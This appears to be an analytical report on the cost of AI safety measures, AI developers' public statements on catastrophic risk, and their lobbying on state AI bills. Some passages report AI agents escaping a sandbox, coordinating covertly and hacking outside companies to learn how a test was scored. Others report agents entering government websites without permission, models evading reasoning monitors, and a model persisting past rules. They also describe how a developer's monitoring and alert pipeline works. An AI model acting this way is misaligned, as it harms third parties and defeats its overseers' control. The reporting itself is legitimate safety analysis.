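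Development effort covers researchers' time, computing for experiments, and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size.

The tax also includes running costs, which Leike doesn't treat as a separate category. A filter that checks every request uses computing power each time someone uses the model, even if the model's answers stay the same. Running costs therefore grow with sales, while development costs are mostly fixed.

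Delay is the time between having a capable model and having one that is safe enough to release. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months. By late 2022, OpenAI could do the same work in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

### What developers have measured

Safety training can make a model less accurate, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how a developer does the training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. When the training examples included reasoning about the request before the refusal, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 7%. When the examples contained only an abrupt refusal, the model became safer but its accuracy fell by about 30%.

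The researchers added safety training as a separate last step. This probably exaggerates the performance loss for a commercial model, because a large developer can combine safety training with other training. OpenAI mixed ordinary text back into InstructGPT's training and reversed most of the drop in its test scores.

Filters have become much cheaper to run. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a set of filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about 3,800 in a million. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a version that reduced the extra computing to about 1% and the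 mistaken refusals to 0.05%, or about 500 in a million.

Most of the saving came from checking in stages. A very cheap detector reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. If the first costs 0.5% of the model's own computing and the second costs 20%, but the second sees only one conversation in forty, together they cost 1%. (These figures are only an illustration.)

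Using the same approach to monitor its own models for misbehaviour costs OpenAI far more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which search the model's actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If its staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

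OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the work it covers, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. The system covers certain training and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models can use tools, and all tool use by its Astra models. If a company monitored a quarter of its models' work at this rate, its total bill for running them would rise by 5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI doesn't plan to charge customers for the monitoring. OpenAI therefore has more to gain from a cheaper safety measure than American electricity companies did in 1990, since they could expect their customers to pay for a scrubber.

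| Measure | Kind of cost | Measured or estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Training a reasoning model to refuse (Huang and colleagues, 2025) | Lost performance | 7–30% lower accuracy on reasoning tests |
| Filters on weapons requests (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) | Running cost; mistaken refusals | 23.7% more computing; 0.38% of requests |
| Later version of the filters (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) | Running cost; mistaken refusals | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of requests |
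| Monitoring models that use tools (OpenAI, 2026) | Running cost | About 20% of the computing monitored |
| Securing research systems (OpenAI, 2026) | Development effort; delay | Two-week pause in some training |

Testing a model before release can be expensive because the tests are dangerous. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Its staff reviewed the halted work piece by piece to decide what could resume. OpenAI says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how much they cost.

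There are few public figures on the cost of outside assessment. An assessor may need little computing power, but the developer has to give it access to an unreleased model, answer its questions and perhaps wait for its findings. The main burdens on the developer would therefore be staff time, delay and the risk of leaks.

### When safety training improves the product

The alignment tax can be negative. When people compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's website, they preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large. GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Training InstructGPT to follow its users' intentions also made it far more useful. Leike thinks most customers would have preferred it even if OpenAI had used much more computing power to run GPT-3.

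The comparison left out content restrictions, which can have the opposite effect. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards made DALL·E 2 harder to use for some legitimate purposes. More people adopted the competitors. Leike points out that the products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

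A developer will pay for safety measures that earn more than they cost, even if it sees no danger. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a task, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent both. Its spending on alignment is therefore poor evidence of how seriously it takes catastrophic risk, just as dropping CFCs from hairspray was poor evidence of what a company thought about the danger to the ozone layer.

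### Delay

OpenAI's slowed release of its Astra model shows some of what delay can involve. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

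OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, at first only for selected organisations, 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. The slowdown may have delayed the release by less than that, since the model might not have been ready on 7 August anyway.

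On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The previous week the company had again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

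A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than OpenAI had planned for a better model. OpenAI had also spent money training a model it never sold. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Safety may not have been the only reason for holding back GPT-6.1. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. A model that ignores its instructions might also have sold badly, in which case OpenAI gave up less by shelving it.

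The cost of a delay depends on what competitors do. In August, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. If only one company waits, its customers can go elsewhere. Leike notes that businesses that use a model through an API can switch suppliers particularly easily, and suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market.

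### Comparing a filter with a two-month delay

Suppose an AI company earns $24 billion a year and spends half of that on the computing that serves its customers. (These figures are invented.) A filter that adds 1% to this computing would cost the company $120 million a year.

The company also has a new model that would raise its revenue by 20%, or $400 million a month. Half of the increase would go on computing, leaving $200 million a month. Holding the model back for two months would cost the company $400 million, enough to pay for the filter for more than three years.

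| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% filter for a year | 1% × $12 billion | $120 million |
| Two-month delay to a model that adds 20% to revenue | 2 × $400 million × ½ | $400 million |
| Two-month delay to a model that adds 5% to revenue | 2 × $100 million × ½ | $100 million |
| 20% monitoring of all customer use for a year | 20% × $12 billion | $2.4 billion |

The two-month delay costs more than running the filter for a year if the new model would add more than 6% to revenue. This is true for a company of any size, because both costs rise in proportion to revenue. A company that delays every new model pays this cost each time.

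But monitoring everything customers do, at OpenAI's rate of 20%, would cost this company six times as much as the two-month delay to its better model. The example leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the two months and never return, which could make the delay much more expensive. If every competitor waited too, few customers would leave, and the company would lose mainly the sales that the better model would have added.

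### What is getting cheaper

The fall from 23.7% to about 1% for Anthropic's filters is the clearest recent drop in cost. AI may now make safety research cheaper too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

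Anyone could measure these ten failures, so the agents could try an idea, check the score and try again. Research on a failure that nobody yet knows how to measure is harder to automate. The models were also small, and a method that makes a small model more honest may not work on a much more capable one.

Leike argued in 2022 that automated alignment research could be worthwhile even if it was very inefficient. Suppose the computing for this research would ordinarily cost 1% as much as developing a new model. If restrictions on the AI doing the research make it need 11 times as much computing, a tax of 1,000%, the research still costs only 11% as much as the new model. This AI isn't competing for customers, so nobody will abandon it for a faster one. Leike added that the tax must not grow much between generations of models, because each generation helps to align the next.

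Time could be a harder constraint than money. Leike wrote that if alignment research falls behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very difficult to coordinate. Automated researchers could help by working faster than people. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

Experience with one generation of models may not keep costs low for the next. Leike warned that the shorter InstructGPT process was a poor guide to the future, because more capable models would eventually need different techniques. In particular, people would struggle to judge a model's work on very hard tasks and would need help from other AI systems. In August 2026 OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its research environment because its models had become better at breaking into computers. A developer's total spending on safety could therefore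 rise even if each safety measure became cheaper every year.

### Costs that research can't remove

Some safety measures cost money because they stop the company from selling something. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers when it released GPT-6 Astra. Companies would pay for a model that finds weaknesses in their software before criminals do, but criminals could use the same ability to attack those companies. Better checks on customers would let OpenAI sell this ability to more people, but it would still have to turn away anyone it couldn't trust, along with some honest customers it couldn't verify.

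GPT-6.1 Astra presented a similar difficulty with a single trait, persistence. An agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong can finish longer tasks, but it may also keep trying when the obstacle is a rule. Researchers might find a way to train models to tell these situations apart. Until they do, the developer has to choose between a less persistent model and a riskier one.

Waiting is also hard to eliminate. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and tests to see how its models behaved before it restarted its largest run. Faster tests would shorten this step, but the company would still have to wait for the results before deciding whether to continue. Even an inexpensive test may take weeks to find a problem that appears only after weeks of use.

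### Cheap measures and effective ones

The measured costs are for particular safeguards, so they don't show what it would cost to make advanced AI safe. For example, Anthropic's filters are meant to stop people from using a model to build weapons of mass destruction, which is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, but they wouldn't prevent a model from acting against its developer's wishes.

OpenAI's monitoring addresses that second danger more directly, but it already has visible limits. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly when testers told them to try. It also found Astra less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. A monitor that catches unintentional mistakes may still miss deliberate concealment, where people would need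 it most.

Regulators could drive a car for 50,000 miles and measure its emissions. Nobody can run a comparable test for catastrophic AI risk, so developers test for smaller failures that they hope are related, such as a model lying in an experiment or leaving its sandbox.

This uncertainty affects whether a cheap measure is worth buying. A measure that removes a share of a danger is worth that share of a complete remedy's value. If managers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and expect it to cost the firm $10 billion, they should be willing to pay up to $1 billion for a complete remedy. If the 1% filter in the example removes a twentieth of the danger, it is worth $50 million to them on these grounds, less than the $120 million it costs each year.

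## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk

CFC producers, power companies and carmakers all began by disputing that their products did serious harm. By contrast, the leaders of several AI companies publicly agreed in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, although nobody could offer them even an expensive way to prevent it.

### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Kevin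 Scott and Eric Horvitz, two senior Microsoft executives, and Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, who helped Elon Musk found xAI that year.

Meta's executives did not sign the *Statement on AI Extinction*, as the organisers pointed out when they announced it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not, according to IT Brew (2023). CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face.

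Signing placed little burden on a company because the statement required no specific action. Altman had criticised an earlier open letter, which called for a pause in AI development, for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) noted that the new statement avoided this problem by leaving out the pause. Unlike DuPont, which had promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, the AI leaders could acknowledge the danger and continue developing AI.

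This suggests that whether a company says it believes in a risk may depend on the cost of what the admission commits it to do. Admitting a risk can cost a company nothing even when the remedy is unaffordable or doesn't exist.

Some of the signers also held this view before they had AI products to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2014, Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

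### A quieter year

Governments lost interest in AI safety before the companies did. Britain hosted governments and developers at the AI Safety Summit in 2023, but France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity.

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AI could go "quite wrong" and suggested that the government license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous. The change was mainly in his view of what the government should do about the danger, so he could have believed in the danger just as firmly both times.

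The companies' written policies are steadier evidence. By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Meta followed in February 2025 with a framework that covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the loss of human control. Although Meta's executives had not signed the sentence about extinction, the company acknowledged in its framework that its models might help someone kill large numbers of people.

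In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned that casualties could run into the millions and called AI companies, including his own, "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He also dismissed slowing down, arguing that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could see no way to persuade them to stop. Anthropic then rewrote its safety framework and dropped its commitments to pause development under certain conditions.

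On 4 June, however, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes an essay Amodei published six days later, asking for mandatory testing and a legal power to stop dangerous releases.

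### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a hacking test, reached the open internet and hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had found a way to communicate on a message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

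OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

The agents were not trying to hurt anyone, so the incident is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. But it is good evidence that capable models can ignore the limits people set for them and cooperate while doing so, which the 2023 signers could only predict.

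A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. By the end of the first day it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune (2026) lists other senior signatories). Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) adds that employees of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also signed, as did some from Hugging Face, the victim of the recent incident.

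### The argument over slowing down

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

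On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Hassabis said the same day that they agreed, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join them. In August he had written that he was surprised that the talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom". On 16 September he argued that every developer already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and could do so alone. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, and that "we didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would".

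One incentive Zuckerberg mentioned was companies' "significant liability" for harm. Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe than a faulty product, because no court can make a company pay more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds the company's assets, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, went further than Zuckerberg, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. A few weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts that earlier statement with his new advice to go as fast as possible whatever anyone else did, but it relies on only an excerpt from the interview. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the full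 version Huang also called safety concerns legitimate and said that companies should go "not faster than we should".

Huang's figure also covers only the period to the end of the decade, because Huang was rejecting Coxon's warning of a catastrophe by then. Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2036, so someone could accept both.

By November, Meta's leaders disagreed among themselves. After an Anthropic employee announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also criticised colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, but said he was proud of the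 safety work he and Zuckerberg had done.

| Company | On the danger | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed in 2023; alignment lead puts extinction above 10% within a decade | Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown |
| OpenAI | Altman signed in 2023; chief scientist says no developer has solved alignment well enough | Altman agreed with Amodei |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed in 2023 | Hassabis agreed with Amodei |
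| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Two co-founders signed in 2023 | Musk agreed with Amodei |
| Microsoft | Two senior executives signed in 2023 | Some employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Meta | Zuckerberg surprised by talk of doom; Wang fears loss of control | Zuckerberg wants each company to set its own pace |
| Nvidia | Huang sees no chance of the world ending by 2030 | Huang would go as fast as safety allows |

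The people in the table mostly agree about how powerful AI will become. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years, and Huang has spoken of the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The group disagrees about whether AI that powerful is likely to get out of control.

### Cost, conviction, politics and events

If cheaper safety makes developers more willing to admit danger, their warnings should get stronger as safety gets cheaper. But OpenAI's warnings grew stronger in 2026 even though pauses and monitoring were making safety more expensive for it. Anthropic's weapons filters became much cheaper, but the 2026 warnings were mostly about a different danger, AI escaping human control.

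Cost more clearly influences the remedies that developers ask for, because slowing down alone is much more expensive than slowing down together. The signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" refers to "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. Anthropic dropped its own commitments to pause and then called for a pause that would bind everyone. A company that took the danger seriously but couldn't afford to act alone would do this. So would a company that only wanted credit for concern, since it would give up nothing until others agreed to pause.

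The founders' earlier convictions explain much of the difference between companies. The four developers whose leaders supported a slowdown in September 2026 all had founders or top executives on the 2023 list, and Meta had none. The two senior people at Meta who have expressed concern, Wang and Zhao, both joined in 2025, so the partial change in Meta's position may have come from hiring people who already thought differently rather than from anyone changing their mind.

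Politics could explain why AI developers were quiet about catastrophic risk in 2025, but not why Amodei and Altman later spoke up. The Trump administration was openly hostile to slowing down. David Sacks, a close ally of the president on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on the day Coxon resigned that America could not pause because China wouldn't. Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". Politics may have mattered more to Huang, whose company needs the government's permission to sell its best chips to China. Trump had phoned Huang while he was on stage and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't adopt the word, but his position soon hardened.

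The break-in fits the timing of Altman's change better than any other explanation, because he began talking about the need to pace development within days of the disclosure. The break-in can't explain Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, which came seven weeks earlier, but Anthropic had also had a shock. In April it had revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades.

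Zuckerberg and Huang read the same news about Hugging Face and did not conclude that the industry should slow down together. Like DuPont and ICI in 1986, AI companies responded differently to the same evidence. Incidents seem to have influenced the people whose own models were involved and who were already inclined to worry.

### Exaggeration and denial

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger. Warning that a technology could end the world makes it sound powerful, which can attract investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that favor rich companies because small ones can't afford to comply. Huang said of the warnings, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons." The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition.

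This suspicion is worth taking seriously, particularly for claims about what a company's own product can do. The danger Anthropic described in its Mythos announcement was also a selling point. But several of the warnings are things an investor doesn't want to hear, such as that the company has no plan for controlling its future products, or that its test agents have hacked two other firms. Warnings have also brought legal trouble. Six days after Amodei proposed a slowdown, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' agreement was an illegal deal between competitors. And Altman and Musk gave their warnings of 2014 and 2015 before either had an AI company that could gain from rules that hurt its rivals.

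Other people suspect that companies play down the danger so that they can keep building. Enough money is at stake to give them a motive. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a slowdown anywhere would mean fewer orders, and its chief executive, Huang, is the most dismissive of the leaders in the table.

A company's financial stake in AI is a poor predictor of what it says about catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could more easily survive a slowdown in AI. Anthropic therefore has more to lose than Meta, yet it is not more dismissive of the danger.

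In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg raises a harder objection to the companies that warn about AI's dangers. He can't see why people who expect AI to take most jobs and leave humanity largely irrelevant would hurry to build it. Their usual answer is that somebody else would build it anyway, and less carefully. This may be true, but it is also a comfortable belief for someone who runs an AI company. Even people who fully accept the danger could therefore be motivated to believe that their own part in building AI helps.

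Zuckerberg's view is also convenient for Meta. He treats the concentration of power as the main danger and proposes to prevent it by giving everyone superintelligence, which Meta plans to sell or give away. Carmakers similarly emphasised crankcase fumes, the part of the smog problem that their cheapest device could fix. He may still be right that it would be dangerous for a few companies to control superintelligence.

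Self-interest can be used to explain any statement a company makes about catastrophe, since a warning might impress investors and a reassurance might protect sales. Suppose a company that cares only about money would issue a warning half the time, depending on what paid better, and an honest company would also do so half the time, depending on what its researchers found. A warning would then be no evidence of which kind of company issued it. If the first company would warn only 10% of the time, a warning would multiply the odds that the company is honest by five. The suspicion of self-interest can be tested only if the person who holds it says beforehand which companies they expect to warn, about what, and when they expect the warnings to stop.

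One such forecast might be that a company will stop warning of catastrophic risk once its warnings lead to rules that hurt it more than its rivals. This is a question about lobbying. State assemblyman Alex Bores has already accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

### Who stays at an AI company

The beliefs of a company's staff also depend on who chooses to work there. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other 80 put it at 5%. The average is 14%. If half of the worried researchers resign, the average among those who remain falls to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company promotes only people from the less worried group, its managers will put the chance at 5%.

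Coxon's resignation is an example of the first process. There is less evidence of the second, and Pachocki and Hubinger hold senior positions despite their views. Fear of AI can also lead people to join a developer to make the technology safer.

Departures like Coxon's could also mislead anyone studying whether cheaper safety changes belief. Suppose 100 researchers fall into four equal groups according to whether they think the danger is serious and whether they think it can be solved, so the two opinions are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the 25 who think it is serious and unsolvable all leave, since they have the best reason to avoid working on AI.

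| | Thinks it can be solved | Thinks it can't be solved |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the danger is serious | 25 stay | 25 leave |
| Doesn't think the danger is serious | 25 stay | 25 stay |

All the remaining researchers who take the danger seriously believe there is a solution, compared with only half of those who don't take it seriously. A survey inside the company would therefore find that people who believe in a solution are more likely to take the danger seriously. This pattern would come entirely from the departure of researchers who took the danger seriously but saw no solution, though it would look the same if hope of a solution had made people willing to face the danger.

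Surveys of a wider group suggest the opposite relationship. In 2025 Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control, and the camps disagreed about how important AI safety is. One would expect this if people simply reason that a controllable technology is less dangerous.

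The survey can't show whether a safety measure makes people more honest about a danger, because "how dangerous is AI?" can mean how bad things would be if nobody took precautions, or how bad they are likely to be given the precautions people will take. A good, cheap safety measure should lower a researcher's answer to the second question without changing their answer to the first. If it raised their answer to the first, that would suggest the measure had made them more honest about the danger. To detect this, a survey would have to ask the two questions separately, before and after the measure appeared, and keep following people who quit.

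## What AI developers lobby for, and whether it follows the cost of compliance

By May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI. If the cost of complying with a law determines whether companies support it, these three should have fought expensive AI laws after that date and accepted cheap ones, without changing what they said about the danger. The closest thing to a test comes from California, where state senator Scott Wiener wrote a demanding AI safety bill in 2024 and a much lighter one in 2025.

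### California's two bills

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered only the largest and most expensive models. Its main provisions would have required developers to secure their models against attack, be able to shut them down completely, take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm and hire outside auditors (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model killed someone or did other serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

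OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It supported the goal of developing AI safely but argued that rules with consequences for national security should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The federal licensing that Altman had suggested fifteen months earlier could have been more burdensome than the bill.

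Local News Matters reported that Meta told legislators the California AI bill would "deter AI innovation", and that Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) also mentions a long letter from Microsoft.

Anthropic had first asked for large cuts to the bill. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted to remove a proposed new regulator and a requirement that cloud companies check who was buying large amounts of computing. Legislators accepted many of its requests. On the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) called the burden of complying feasible "for companies like ours"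 and warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. Musk also wrote that California should probably pass the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped an audit requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million.

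Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three days after the last amendments, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. Senator Scott Wiener's office also said the bill would write into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made.

OpenAI was less willing. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so the change would have let it comply with the California law at almost no cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against the bill.

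Opposition softened as the cost of compliance fell from SB 1047 to SB 53. Anthropic went from cautiously approving of the first bill to endorsing the second, and OpenAI went from outright opposition to asking for a way around the requirements. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047 but offered to drop its opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended it. None of them had to change its public view of the danger to do this. But OpenAI resisted SB 53 even though the bill required little more than the company was already doing, so a low cost didn't guarantee its support.

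### What compliance would have cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic estimated the cost of compliance in its letters, but the penalties allow a rough comparison. If the computing to train a model cost $200 million, the largest fine under SB 1047 would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its strictest duties.

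Under SB 1047, lawsuits could have cost developers more than fines would have. A coalition of business groups complained in a letter published by CCIA (2024) that the bill would make developers liable for harm caused by models that other people built from theirs. Amodei read the bill more mildly, as clarifying existing law and tying a developer's liability to the quality of its safety plan.

The expected cost of liability depends on how likely a company thinks a disaster is. Suppose a developer would owe $5 billion if its model contributed to one. If its managers put the chance at 1 in 100, the expected cost is $50 million. If they put it at 1 in 10,000, it is $500,000. A company that privately thinks catastrophe is likely therefore has more reason to fight a liability law than one that thinks the danger is imaginary, unless its main fear is many lawsuits over smaller harms. Opposition to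 SB 1047 is thus poor evidence that a company doubted the risk.

### New York, Illinois and the outside audit

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill required audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back some of what she had cut, including a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, but the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million (Engadget, *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*). The final version also dropped the audit requirement, after months of negotiations that *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as heavily influenced by industry.

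When Hochul signed the act on 19 December, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should handle such matters. OpenAI may therefore have objected to state laws partly because of their cost. But the federal alternative had also become less likely. In 2024 OpenAI had pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

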